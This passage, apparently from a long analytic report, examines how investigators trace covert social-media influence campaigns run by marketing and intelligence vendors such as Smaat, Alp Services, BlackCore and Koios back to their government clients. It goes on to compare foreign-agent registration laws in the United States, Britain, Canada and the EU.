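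A search for contractors would also miss work that the Pentagon does through its own appointees. In August 2026 the Washington Post, as quoted in Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026), reported that the department had secretly given government roles to several conservative veterans with large followings on X. They promoted defence secretary Pete Hegseth's views and attacked his critics without disclosing their roles. One was Kurt Schlichter, a retired army colonel with nearly 620,000 followers. The Post relied on unnamed sources and on Pentagon records, which listed one of the men with a government email address and an office assignment. It is unclear how much the men were paid, if anything, and the Pentagon did not answer questions. Their accounts are real, so a platform looking for fake ones would have no reason to remove them.

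### Marketing firms in the Gulf and Egypt

In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar. Over the next two years, marketing and technology companies in the region ran thousands of accounts that took their side. Facebook and Twitter exposed four of these companies in 2019.

| Firm | Takedown | Size | The platform's account of the firm's part |
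|---|---|---|---|
| New Waves (Egypt) and Newave (UAE) | Facebook, August | 387 accounts, pages and other items, some of them connected to the two firms | "Links" to both firms |
| DotDev (UAE and Egypt) | Twitter, September | 267 accounts | Created and managed the accounts |
| Smaat (Saudi Arabia) | Twitter, December | 88,000 accounts, of which Twitter disclosed 5,929 | Created, bought or managed the accounts for its clients |

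The Facebook count comes from *Facebook Disabled Assets Linked to Egypt and UAE-Based Firms*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Many of the posts were not political. Facebook (2019) described pages about fashion, animals, humour and crafts, whose owners also posted about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, the Saudi-led war in Yemen and independence for Somaliland. Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, published sample posts, one of which claimed that the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar controlled 99 percent of his country.

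DotDev's accounts mainly attacked Qatar and Iran and supported Saudi Arabia, according to BBC Monitoring's *Facebook removes 'fake' UAE, Egypt accounts for paid disinformation operation*. In October 2019 Facebook removed more accounts run by marketing firms in the UAE and Egypt, backed by tens of thousands of dollars of advertising. BBC Monitoring thought they were part of the larger operation Facebook had found in August.

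All these posts matched the foreign policy of the UAE and its allies, which suggests a motive but does not identify the client. It could have been a ministry or a businessman seeking a ministry's favour. Advertising receipts would help identify the client only if the money came from the client's own account, because agencies normally buy advertisements in their own name. Platforms rarely publish replies from the firms they accuse, so an investigator has to ask the firms directly before repeating the accusation.

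### Smaat's clients

Smaat, a digital marketing company, managed Twitter accounts for prominent Saudis, many government departments and commercial customers. Twitter's *New disclosures to our archive of state-backed information operations* attributed 5,929 of its accounts to a "significant state-backed information operation" that originated in Saudi Arabia.

*Analysis of Twitter Takedown of State-Backed Operation* quotes Twitter as saying that Smaat appeared to have run the accounts on behalf of its clients, "but not necessarily with the knowledge of" them. A government department might therefore have hired Smaat to run its official account without knowing about the fake accounts that praised its policies. The department might also have known, and Twitter could not prove it. The word "state-backed" in the announcement is a stronger claim than Twitter's evidence about the clients supports.

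The connection to the Saudi state has some other support. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia* notes that US prosecutors accused Ahmed Almutairi, one of Smaat's founders, of recruiting Twitter employees to spy for Saudi Arabia. But the accusation is about spying and doesn't show who ordered any of the tweets.

The sample is also hard to interpret because Twitter called the 5,929 accounts the "core portion" of the network, while the Stanford Internet Observatory described them as randomly sampled. They had posted about 32 million tweets, or roughly 5,400 each. If Twitter chose the most political accounts, the sample would exaggerate how political the other 82,000 were, and most of those may have been ordinary commercial spam. If the sample was random, the share of political tweets in it should roughly hold for the whole network. Investigators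 need to know which description is right before they apply a percentage from the sample to the whole network.

### Alp Services and Abu Dhabi

The evidence about the client is much better for Alp Services, a Swiss private investigation firm whose work targeted named people. That evidence came from leaked documents and a lawsuit, not from a platform's takedown notice.

Alp offered its services to the UAE in 2017 and promised to use confidential "dark PR" techniques, according to documents that Hazim Nada says anonymous hackers gave him. Nada founded Lord Energy, a Swiss-based commodity trader that declared bankruptcy in April 2019 after banks stopped working with it. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international news service, reported that he sued in Washington in January 2024. He claims that the UAE and its state oil company saw his exports of Algerian oil as a threat.

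David Kirkpatrick published the first long account in The New Yorker in March 2023. He described a covert campaign that portrayed Lord Energy as a cover for Islamist movements and later for terrorism, and reported that the UAE's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Zayed, had hired Alp. Alp received at least €5.7 million from August 2017, according to *Alp Services* (2024), a fact sheet from the Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University project on Islamophobia. Alp also sent Emirati intelligence the names of more than 1,000 people and 400 organisations in 18 European countries, describing them as part of a Muslim Brotherhood network.

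A vendor wrote that list for its client, so it deserves the same suspicion as the Social Design Agency's reports. It is not evidence that the people on it belonged to the Brotherhood.

In a more detailed accusation, the claimants in the lawsuit allege that the UAE and senior officials "managed, directed, and bankrolled" the campaign, according to *Hazim Nada et al v. United Arab Emirates et al*, OffshoreAlert's summary of the amended complaint. They are also suing Alp, its head Mario Brero and an Abu Dhabi company called Ariaf Studies and Research. The complaint is one side's account, which a court has to test before it can be treated as fact. The UAE's foreign ministry and Alp did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the original suit.

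As with the files leaked from the Social Design Agency, investigators should check Nada's documents against records the hackers did not control, such as bank transfers, recipients' copies of emails and the publication dates of the articles Alp allegedly arranged. If the money came through Ariaf, the claimants would also need to show that the company acted for the state.

### AI in the Gulf cases

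These Gulf cases predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. There is little public evidence that Gulf governments have since hired companies to run AI campaigns. The main lead is an influence-for-hire service that Anthropic caught in 2025 using Claude, partly to promote Emirati interests. That work may have had a private client, and one case can't establish how common the practice is. Although it doesn't prove that more cases exist, AI would save a vendor like Smaat or DotDev a lot of work, which is a reason to look for them.

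### What a takedown notice can prove

A takedown notice is good evidence of coordination. Platforms can see internet addresses, devices, payments and account histories that outsiders can't, and they have little reason to invent a network on their own service. But the public usually has to take the technical evidence on trust, as it did with the American network in 2022.

When a notice goes further and names a firm, the wording matters. "Created and managed", as in the DotDev case, attributes the accounts to the company. "Links to" a company could mean that its employees ran every account, or that a few accounts shared an office connection. A careful reader should not replace the platform's wording with a stronger claim.

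A platform also sees only the activity on its own service. Meta found about $2,500 of advertising in the American network, compared with a contract worth $493 million. The advertising figure can't show how much the campaign cost, because Meta's records don't include salaries, software or work on other platforms.

Platforms decide which networks to remove and when to disclose them. In the summer of 2020 Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts, according to Reuters. The military replied that many of the accounts served counterterrorism and asked Facebook not to remove them. It promised to stop the Covid propaganda, and some of the accounts stayed active. Meta's public report on a military-linked network came more than two years later. The lack of a takedown notice is therefore weak evidence that a government runs no fake accounts,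 especially when the government can speak privately to the platform. AI companies are in the same position when their own government is the customer.

A removal can also destroy evidence. X deleted the 300 Philippine accounts after Reuters asked about them, and other researchers could no longer examine their posts. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory learned more about how the campaign in Central Asia worked from accounts still active on two Russian platforms. Investigators should save the posts, profile pages and follower lists before they contact the platform.

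### Why fewer notices appear

Public reporting on takedowns used to be much more frequent. Meta's list of its threat announcements has 23 entries for 2019, 19 each for 2020 and 2021, and six for 2024. The counts overstate the decline because Meta moved from separate announcements to quarterly reports that each cover several networks. Some entries also concern hackers or policy. Meta last updated the list in December 2024, but it may have continued reporting since then.

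Twitter changed more sharply. From October 2018 it published data on state-backed operations, including the Smaat accounts, in an archive that thousands of researchers used. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it stopped adding to the archive and began charging for data that researchers could previously collect for free.

In August 2024 Meta shut down another source, CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory had used it to spot the purchased followers in Central Asia. Meta's replacement is open only to approved researchers at universities and non-profits, so most newsrooms can't use it.

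The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024. Conservative groups had sued it, and Republicans in Congress had investigated it, accusing its researchers of helping the government censor Americans. Stanford denied that outside pressure had closed the group and pointed to the end of its founding grants. Both the pressure and the end of the grants may have contributed, since legal costs and political attacks make a research group harder to fund.

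Platforms have their own reasons to publish less. Investigating a network takes skilled staff and brings in no revenue, and naming a government can cause the company trouble in a country where it does business. The benefits also go mostly to others. Twitter and Meta gained little when the Pentagon stepped up its review of its fake accounts after *Unheard Voice* appeared.

Commercial research firms still investigate influence operations, but their reports are not always easy to get. Graphika now requires readers to fill in a form before downloading *Unheard Voice*, so an investigator who cites the study should keep a copy.

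## Tracing a campaign to a company and the company to a government

Investigators without a platform's internal records have to work from posts, web addresses, company registers and people willing to talk. The investigations of BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence campaigns, show how they do this. Several groups looked into the company in 2026, and they came much closer to identifying a client for its work in Angola than for the campaign that French officials suspect it of running in France.

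The work has four links, in this order:

1. Group the accounts that behave as if one operator ran them.
2. Connect the group to infrastructure, meaning the servers, web addresses, phone numbers and software behind it.
3. Connect the infrastructure to a vendor.
4. Connect the vendor to a client through a contract, a payment, an instruction or a witness.

An investigator should state a separate confidence for each link in the chain from campaign to government. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of three links, assuming the earlier ones hold, can be only 73 percent sure of the whole chain. If the whole case gets a single "likely", readers also can't tell which link is weak.

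Anyone who obtains a contract can start tracing from the client, as readers of the Social Design Agency's files did. They still need evidence for the other links, because a contract does not show which accounts belonged to the campaign.

### Grouping the accounts by behaviour

In February 2026 someone set up four websites to discredit La France Insoumise (LFI), a hard-left French party, before the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March. The sites and their Facebook pages attacked three candidates: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Two of them faced accusations of serious crimes, which the French agency Viginum judged plainly false or misleading. Viginum detected the operation in March and named it Rokh Solis. The Social Science Research Council's *Rokh Solis* briefly summarizes the findings in English.

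The name refers to an information manipulation set, which VIGINUM defines as a set of behaviours, tools and tactics. This lets the agency group accounts and name the group before it knows who runs them.

Viginum found that 138 accounts had posted 338 comments on the three main Facebook pages. About a third of them had commented on at least two of the pages. Another 39 accounts shared the campaign's material in Facebook groups, and 23 of those had joined the same right-wing group on the same day, five months before the websites existed. A further 48 accounts promoted Angola's government.

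The strongest evidence of a common operator is a typing error that many accounts made at once. Just after midnight on 6 March, at least 21 accounts posted a link to one of the sites under a post by Piquemal, all within about a minute and all with the same row of stray asterisks in front of the address. People who share an opinion may use the same words, but they are unlikely to make the same typing error at the same moment. A different mistake exposed some of the Angolan accounts, which commented in French on the announcements of a Portuguese-speaking government.

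Rented accounts can mislead an investigator. About 500 Facebook pages liked the first post of one fake blog on the day it appeared. Many described themselves as beauty pages, and they appear to belong to a service that sells likes to anyone. Viginum also found 256 accounts that had posted 1,400 comments aimed mainly at Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, and his party. Those accounts otherwise mostly promoted lifestyle and cryptocurrency posts. Two campaigns that buy likes from the same seller will share accounts even if different operators run them, so accounts that only like posts are weak evidence of a common operator, while accounts that write, share and join groups to a plan are stronger evidence.

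### Connecting the group to infrastructure

The four websites used Cloudflare, which hides a server's real address. Viginum got around this by sending a "pingback", a message that WordPress sites answer automatically and directly from the real server. Two of the sites shared a server address and a registration date, and images on three of them carried the same author's name. Viginum concluded with high confidence that the four sites formed one system.

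It then found several signs of a foreign operator. File names on one site contained Hebrew characters. The design account behind an image on another site appeared to be in Israel, as did a TikTok account that posed as a French Catholic movement. An operator could plant any of these signs, and a Hebrew file name is very easy to fake.

This operator used false identities. The same campaign revived the name of Forsane Alizza, a dissolved French Islamist group, and had the invented Catholic movement warn against a fake voting guide for Muslims. When members of the far-right National Rally received threatening messages signed Forsane Alizza in October 2025, the French news site Atlantico raised the possibility of a Russian operation.

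The TikTok account is better evidence than the file names, because it would have been harder to fake. It opened in September 2024 and posted videos in English with a pro-Israel hashtag until June 2025. It took its French name that August, but the sound on one of its videos was still labelled "Ireland Real News". To frame an Israeli operator this way, someone would have had to start 18 months before the vote and leave the clue where few people would look.

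Even genuine clues of this kind show only where the operators are. Al-Monitor (2024) described a campaign of more than 900 Facebook advertisements against Qatar that Meta traced to Vietnam. Vietnam has no obvious quarrel with Qatar, so somebody elsewhere may well have paid the people who placed the advertisements.

French officials can declare an operation foreign digital interference without knowing who paid for it. The official criteria, as listed by the government information site Vie publique, require misleading content, artificial distribution, possible harm to the nation's fundamental interests, and the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign state or foreign non-state body. A foreign company is a non-state body, so a French announcement of "foreign interference" does not mean that France has blamed a government.

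### Connecting the infrastructure to a vendor

Reuters reported on 13 May 2026 that French authorities suspected BlackCore, and five days later Haaretz traced the operation to Tel Aviv (Citizen Lab, *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire*, 2026). Stargardter (2026) reported for Reuters that BlackCore deleted its website after the agency asked about it. The company had advertised there to governments and political campaigns, and it has not answered Reuters' questions.

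Viginum could find no legal registration for BlackCore in Israel, so there were no directors or financial accounts to check. The agency worked instead from archived copies of the company's website dating from August 2025. One page advertised a stock of 1,600 fake accounts and described placing them in online communities, as the French operation had done. This only weakly links BlackCore to the operation, since many vendors work that way.

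Viginum's evidence from servers is stronger, although its quality varies. The value of a shared server depends on how many other customers use it.

BlackCore's page for proposals was on a server whose settings named two other web addresses. Those led to tools for finding Facebook groups on a chosen subject and for generating the personal details of fake people. The mail server behind one of those addresses served only three web addresses, and one of the others belonged to an apparently fake Palestinian charity. Because so few addresses shared the mail server, the link between BlackCore and the charity is hard to explain by chance.

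Viginum also noted that another Israeli company's website had the same four IP addresses as BlackCore's main site. But three of them are standard addresses that Wix, a website-building service, gives its customers, so unrelated sites built with Wix would share them too.

The evidence linking BlackCore to the French accounts runs through Angola. One archived page referred to training that BlackCore gave Angola's government in February 2026. A phone number on the fake charity's site led, through a TikTok account, to a Facebook page about Angolan politics that had joined the same groups as the 48 pro-government accounts. Two of the accounts that had shared the French material also liked posts by four of the Angolan accounts, and one Angolan account had earlier used a French name. Each of these steps is plausible, but if the accounts were rented, the overlap between the French and Angolan accounts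 might not mean that the same company ran both.

Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, has linked the campaigns to BlackCore more firmly than his deputy or the agency's technical findings have. He told a press conference that technical work had led the agency to BlackCore. His deputy told Pédech only that the operation might have features in common with the firm's activity. In its technical findings, Viginum called an Israeli company the probable source of the campaigns, but added that BlackCore was one of so many connected firms that it could not establish which of them had done what.

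Some of those connections are social. Viginum mapped people who followed one another on Instagram and who appeared in photographs from the same law firm. Such ties can suggest whom to interview, but they do not show who worked on a campaign.

The Israeli newspaper Calcalist made that mistake in another case. In September 2025, in a story about a campaign for Qatar, it described an American investor as a partner in Koios, an Israeli firm. CTech (2025), the paper's English-language site, carried the full retraction ten weeks later. The paper had no evidence that he had taken part in any campaign, and he had only invested in the company.

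Investigators had better evidence against STOIC, a Tel Aviv marketing firm that ran fake accounts aimed at American politicians in 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that publicly visible source code and a GitHub username pointed to the firm. Meta and OpenAI also named it from their own records, which outsiders rarely see. Researchers could then look for more of its accounts, and DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) found at least 12 accounts promoting a website that Meta and OpenAI had already tied to STOIC.

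### Connecting the vendor to a client

A contract proves a relationship between a company and a government, but it may cover only legitimate work, as a ministry's contract with the Saudi firm Smaat might have done. A payment can arrive through several companies, and the last one to send the money may not be the client. An instruction, such as a message approving a particular post, is the best evidence of the link because it shows control as well as money. A witness may know all of this, but may also hold a grudge or be guessing.

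None of these is publicly available for the French campaign. Brillant said his agency could not identify the sponsors, "if indeed they exist". His caution is justified, because BlackCore opened only months before the vote and might have run the campaign on its own initiative to impress buyers. Israel's embassy in Paris said the country had no intention of interfering in French politics and was waiting for details from the French inquiry.

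When no such evidence exists, people tend to ask who benefited, which can badly mislead them. LFI is critical of Israel, and some of the accounts had also shared posts by ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. That is not evidence that ELNET or Israel's government paid, because anyone can share a public post, and an operator might do so to give a fake account a believable history. LFI's local rivals stood to gain too, as did any private donor who disliked the party. Someone who found the fake charity first would have looked for a pro-Palestinian sponsor, although the charity shared a mail server with the tools linked to BlackCore.

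The evidence about Angola goes further because it connects BlackCore to people on the government's payroll. Citizen Lab identified a BlackCore training programme for Angolan government employees that included launching a supervised influence operation. Viginum also found signs of activity in Togo. Reuters asked both governments for comment and did not immediately receive any.

The 48 accounts may have come out of that programme, but this is less certain, and Viginum offers it only as a hypothesis. Truth Africa's *Who is Maria Alberto, and her ghost army of digital sockpuppets?* describes dozens of similar accounts that had praised Angola's president for at least three years, so those accounts must predate BlackCore's website.

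Another Israeli vendor, Mind Force, had also worked in Angola. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Mind Farce* reproduces the LinkedIn profile of an employee who listed the Angolan government as his client. Some of the pro-government accounts may therefore be left over from an earlier contractor. *Uíge* (2026), by Maka Angola, an Angolan outlet critical of the government, reasonably argues that the findings warrant answers but that the network's sponsors remain unidentified.

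| Link | France | Angola |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to one another | High: the same error in the same minute | High: the same reposts, and stray comments in French |
| Group to infrastructure | High for the websites, lower for the accounts | Moderate: a phone number leads to a page in the same groups |
| Infrastructure to vendor | Moderate: the path runs through the Angolan accounts | High for the training, moderate for the 48 accounts |
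| Vendor to client | No evidence | High that government employees took part, lower that they ran the 48 accounts |

The strong evidence in the Angolan column does not fill the gap in the French one. Even if Angola's government hired BlackCore, that would not show who, if anyone, hired it to attack LFI.

### When a vendor has several clients

Attribution is much harder when a network serves several clients, as one that came to light in November 2026 shows. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that had posted thousands of times over the previous year, generally in support of the chipmaker Nvidia. They opposed limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and insulted legislators who supported the limits. They also backed the Rapid Support Forces, a party to Sudan's civil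 war that the United States has accused of genocide.

The grouping looks sound. After a damaging newspaper story about Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six of the accounts defended him in nearly the same words. Another account had earlier posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. X lists about 80 percent of the accounts as American, but nearly all of those listings carry a warning that the location may be wrong.

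Model Republic, a publication of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. In the article's web address, it is called the Koios campaign. Nvidia told the group it had recently learned of the accounts and had been unable to find their source.

The posts favoured Nvidia, but that does not show that Nvidia paid for them, because chip resellers, investors and Chinese buyers would also gain from looser export rules. Udinmwen (2026), in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, reported that more than 80 real influencers had also received money to promote chip sales to China. The shared message does not show whether that campaign and the fake accounts had the same client.

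The posts about Sudan are also easy to misread as evidence that the United Arab Emirates, which is accused of a role in the war, paid for the 400 accounts. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked a campaign partly about Sudan to Emirati officials "with high confidence", but that was a different campaign, and Anthropic relied on evidence that only a model provider holds.

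But The Times of Israel has described Koios as an operator of an earlier campaign for Qatar, with which the UAE had broken off relations in 2017. If both reports are right, the firm's clients don't necessarily share a foreign policy, so knowing who paid for one campaign is weak evidence of who paid for the next.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker the inference becomes. Suppose an investigator thinks, before reading any posts, that there is a 20 percent chance that state X hired a certain vendor, or odds of 1 to 4. If X did hire the vendor, the network has a 90 percent chance of carrying posts that favour X. Each of the vendor's other clients has a 10 percent chance of producing such posts for its own reasons, perhaps because it is an ally of X.

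If the vendor has one client, the chance of seeing posts that favour X is 90 percent when that client is X and 10 percent when it is someone else. Seeing such posts therefore multiplies the odds that X is the client by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69 percent.

With ten clients, posts favouring X are likely even if X is not a client. The chance that at least one of the ten produces them is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, compared with 96 percent if X is one of the ten. The posts are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely when X is a client, and seeing them raises the probability that X is a client from 20 percent to 27 percent.

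| Invented case | Chance of the posts if X is a client | Chance if X is not | Ratio | Probability that X is a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client, posts that suit many parties | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Ten clients, posts that suit many parties | 96% | 65% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Ten clients, posts that suit almost nobody but X | 91% | 10% | 9.5 | 70% |

In the last row, each of the other clients has only a 1 percent chance of producing the posts. Very specific content can therefore make up for a long client list. Few people besides Angola's rulers would pay to promote their government's routine announcements, while many people might pay to attack LFI or defend chip exports.

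The calculation keeps the starting odds fixed to isolate how much evidence the posts add. In practice, a vendor with ten clients is more likely than one with fewer to have X among them, so an investigator might start above 20 percent. But the result would still be only the probability that X is a client. X might have hired the vendor for other work, and another client might have paid for the posts.

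### Whether outsourcing hides the client

Governments are usually thought to hire companies to hide their own involvement, which is easier to trace when politicians use their own staff. In 2020, for example, Facebook removed a network that supported Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic network linked to Bolsonaro allies* (2020) connected it to current and former staff of five officials, including the president and two of his sons. Once researchers had identified the operators, they knew whose offices employed them. Similar work on Rokh Solis led instead to a company with no registration and no known customer in France.

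The possibility that a contractor ran a campaign can protect a government from blame, even when other evidence points to that government. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) examined a network of X profiles whose posts were partly synchronised with Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. It tested rival explanations and found that the evidence best fitted either an unidentified Israeli government agency or a subcontractor working under its close supervision. Israel could deny that its staff had run the accounts, and nobody could disprove the denial with public evidence. Whether the supervision would make the state legally responsible is a separate question.

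Payments can also pass through enough companies to hide their origin. In the Qatari case, according to The Times of Israel, the money went through the British subsidiary of a company owned by two former Israeli security officials. That company hired Koios and another firm, Perception, to run the campaign. The newspaper's *Netanyahu aides led PR campaign to boost Qatar’s image* reports that Haaretz had obtained campaign documents with Perception's logo. Perception called the story "fake news".

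Vendors can also survive exposure better than a ministry can. *Viginum Just Wrote a Sales Brochure for Blackcore Disinformation*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that BlackCore is really selling this resilience. An exposed vendor drops its brand, keeps its tools and renames its accounts. This is only one blogger's reading, but some evidence fits it. Several accounts from the French campaign changed names in March, and a connected website that the press had not mentioned was still online when Viginum finished its work.

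Outsourcing also creates records and witnesses that the client does not control. According to Haaretz, Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs feared exposure, so it had a private organisation run the STOIC campaign. FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, found the campaign in March 2024. Arab News reports that by early June the New York Times had named the ministry as the organiser and funder, citing documents and officials involved. Israel's minister denied it.

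Freelancers leave traces too. Someone ordered the fake Palestinian charity's logo on the marketplace Fiverr and then left a public review. The same customer had reviewed AI-made videos that seem to have been aimed at audiences in Togo or Gabon. The Mind Force employee volunteered his client's name on LinkedIn.

To sell their work, vendors also have to describe it to strangers. Reporters posing as buyers recorded members of Team Jorge offering fake accounts, hacking, false intelligence and blackmail. The group, which includes people with experience in Israel's security services, said it had worked on dozens of presidential elections, for fees in the millions of dollars.

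The reporters confirmed two of the group's claims, that it could get into the messaging accounts of important political targets and that it could run campaigns through fake accounts. According to OCCRP, the group also appears to have meddled in Kenya's 2022 presidential election.

The recordings are much better evidence about Team Jorge than about its customers. A seller has an incentive to invent famous clients, just as the Social Design Agency inflated its results. Showing who paid for the work in Kenya would still require a payment record, a message or a witness from the customer's side.

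Leaked files can supply evidence that outside observers cannot get from a campaign's posts. Layan and Peruchon (2026) used leaked documents to tie "The Company", an organisation behind smear campaigns in South Africa and Namibia, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The documents also mention $3,000 a month for an adviser to a senior South African politician.

These examples do not show how often outsourcing keeps a client hidden, because a campaign whose client was never identified rarely becomes famous. Campaigns that investigators traced starting from the accounts are a fairer sample, and for most of those in the preceding sections, investigators did not prove who the client was. Mandiant could not name the customer behind the sites that used Shanghai Haixun, Anthropic could not name LKM's customer, and Twitter could not show that Smaat's clients knew about its fake accounts. When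 a client's name did become known, the source was usually a leak, a lawsuit, a sales meeting or an insider.

Some of those insiders would have been there without the vendor, because a ministry that does the work itself also employs people who may talk. The New York Times relied on officials for the STOIC story, and Reuters used both former officials and contractors to uncover the Pentagon's campaign against China's vaccine. Hiring a company adds the risk of exposure through its sales pitches, invoices and freelancers, and through leaks from its other customers. On the evidence so far, these expose the vendor more often than the client.

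Outsourcing therefore seems to increase deniability, most clearly in the first weeks or months. Le Monde exposed the French operation six days before the first round of voting, and the operators quickly deleted most of the accounts at its centre. When Brillant spoke to the press three months later, long after the election, he still could not say who had paid.

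## Choosing among disclosure laws, sanctions and prosecution

In June 2026 French officials named BlackCore but could not name its client, which limited which laws they could use. A law against secretly working for a foreign state requires proof that a state was involved. Other measures require officials to prove only who did the work, or that an advertisement was unlabelled, but they rarely apply to whoever ordered the campaign.

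### What FARA covers

Congress passed FARA in 1938, hoping that publicity would deter foreign propaganda. Clock Tower X could lawfully campaign for Israel once it had registered, because the act doesn't ban such campaigns. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale's online handbook, *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, lists foreign governments, parties, companies and other organisations as possible foreign principals. Prosecutors can therefore prove a violation without tracing the money to a state.

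The act also defines an agent broadly. The definition covers people in the United States who do political or publicity work at the request of a foreign client or of an intermediary that the client largely finances. Adding another agency in the middle doesn't remove the duty to register. But the act covers only work done within the United States, so a vendor posting from Istanbul or Moscow normally has nothing to file.

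A wilful violation of the Foreign Agents Registration Act can bring up to five years in prison. In a civil case, the Justice Department can only ask a court to order compliance, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Attorney General Announces Shift in Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement Priorities* (2025). In 2022 the department sued the casino developer Steve Wynn to make him register for alleged lobbying on China's behalf in 2017. Wynn denied having been an agent. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the alleged relationship had ended. A vendor that finishes a short campaign before anyone notices could use the same defence.

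The department doesn't always sue, either. In 2020 it told AJ+, a US affiliate of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. More than five years later, AJ+ had not registered and the department had not sued it, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update*.

### The 2025 change in criminal enforcement

On her first day as US attorney general in February 2025, Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. She also restricted criminal charges under FARA and section 951 of the federal criminal code to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", according to the memo that Caplin & Drysdale published. Section 951 punishes people who act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general. Its maximum sentence is ten years, twice that under FARA, according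 to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*.

King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) points out that the new policy, read literally, may exclude influence operators altogether, because they put information into the country rather than taking it out as spies do. The loss of the task force may matter as much, because many of the criminal investigations began there, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026).

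The memo soon affected the case against Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman, and his wife. Prosecutors dropped the FARA-related charges, and a judge approved the dismissal in August 2025. Other older cases continued. In 2026 a jury convicted David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, of FARA violations, Caplin & Drysdale reported. Rivera resembles an influence vendor because his consulting company had signed a $50 million contract with the American arm of Venezuela's state oil company.

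The new charges fit the memo better. In November the US Department of Justice announced a case against a man accused of spying on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company (*Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). In September the department had made a FARA announcement unusual enough that Aaron and Hickey (2026) devoted a podcast to it, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, by the law firm Wiley, described a department press release as a reminder that criminal and civil penalties still applied after a "relatively quiet" period for criminal enforcement.

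The Justice Department's recent advisory opinions narrowed the exemptions from registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach*. But in August 2026 the department said it planned a final rule that would widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms often use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The rule is also expected to clarify how to label digital material, which matters because chatbots may repeat the text without its label.

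Prosecutors could also use FARA against the wrong people, pursuing campaigners more and hired propagandists less. In September 2025 Trump issued a memorandum on domestic terrorism that told investigators to look for FARA violations by non-profit groups and their foreign funders. Covert vendors also can't rely on the present leniency, because the next attorney general can withdraw the memo behind it and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.

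### Registers in Britain, Canada and the EU

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme opened on 1 July 2025, and failing to register became punishable that October. Anyone whom a foreign power directs to influence British politics must register within 28 days or risk two years in prison. A stricter tier for Russia and Iran covers almost any activity they direct in the UK. Their agents must register within ten days and before starting work, or risk up to five years in prison. VinciWorks' *The UK’s Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is live* gives these deadlines.

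The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme applies only when a foreign power directs the activity. A request counts as direction if a contract, payment or pressure backs it, but money given without any instruction does not. Unlike FARA, the scheme does not cover work for private foreign clients. Under the UK government's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme enhanced tier*, officials can issue an information notice that compels someone to explain an arrangement. FARA officials have no equivalent power in civil cases, although Skadden notes that bills in Congress would create one.

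China isn't in the stricter tier, so an agent of a Chinese ministry faces only the lighter duties. DLA Piper (2026) reported in March that the government was considering adding some Chinese state-owned entities to the stricter tier.

Canada's register is newer. Agents who have made an arrangement since 4 August 2026 must register within 14 days of making it, according to the Government of Canada's *Registration and compliance*. Officials can impose fines, which are meant to promote compliance rather than punish (Canada Gazette, 2026).

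The European Union does not yet have such a register. The European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying for non-EU governments in December 2023, and the European Parliament adopted its position on 27 November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025). Parliament's version would create national registers linked across the EU and cover communication campaigns as well as meetings with officials. The Brussels Times reports that diplomacy, media services, legal advice and academic research would be exempt.

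BILL's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation*, a legislative tracker, lists the proposal as under negotiation between Parliament and the governments, with its last activity on 19 December 2025. That may overstate its progress, because the governments issued a progress report that month, which they usually do when ministers haven't agreed a common position.

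Some of the opposition comes from civil society groups. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* warns that vague definitions could help governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey brand critical organisations as foreign agents. The danger is real, because a government can use almost the same form to register paid agents and to blacklist charities it finds troublesome.

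A vendor hired to hide its client won't sign up for any of these registers. The registers still help prosecutors, who can charge the vendor with failing to register without proving that any post was false or that anyone believed it.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

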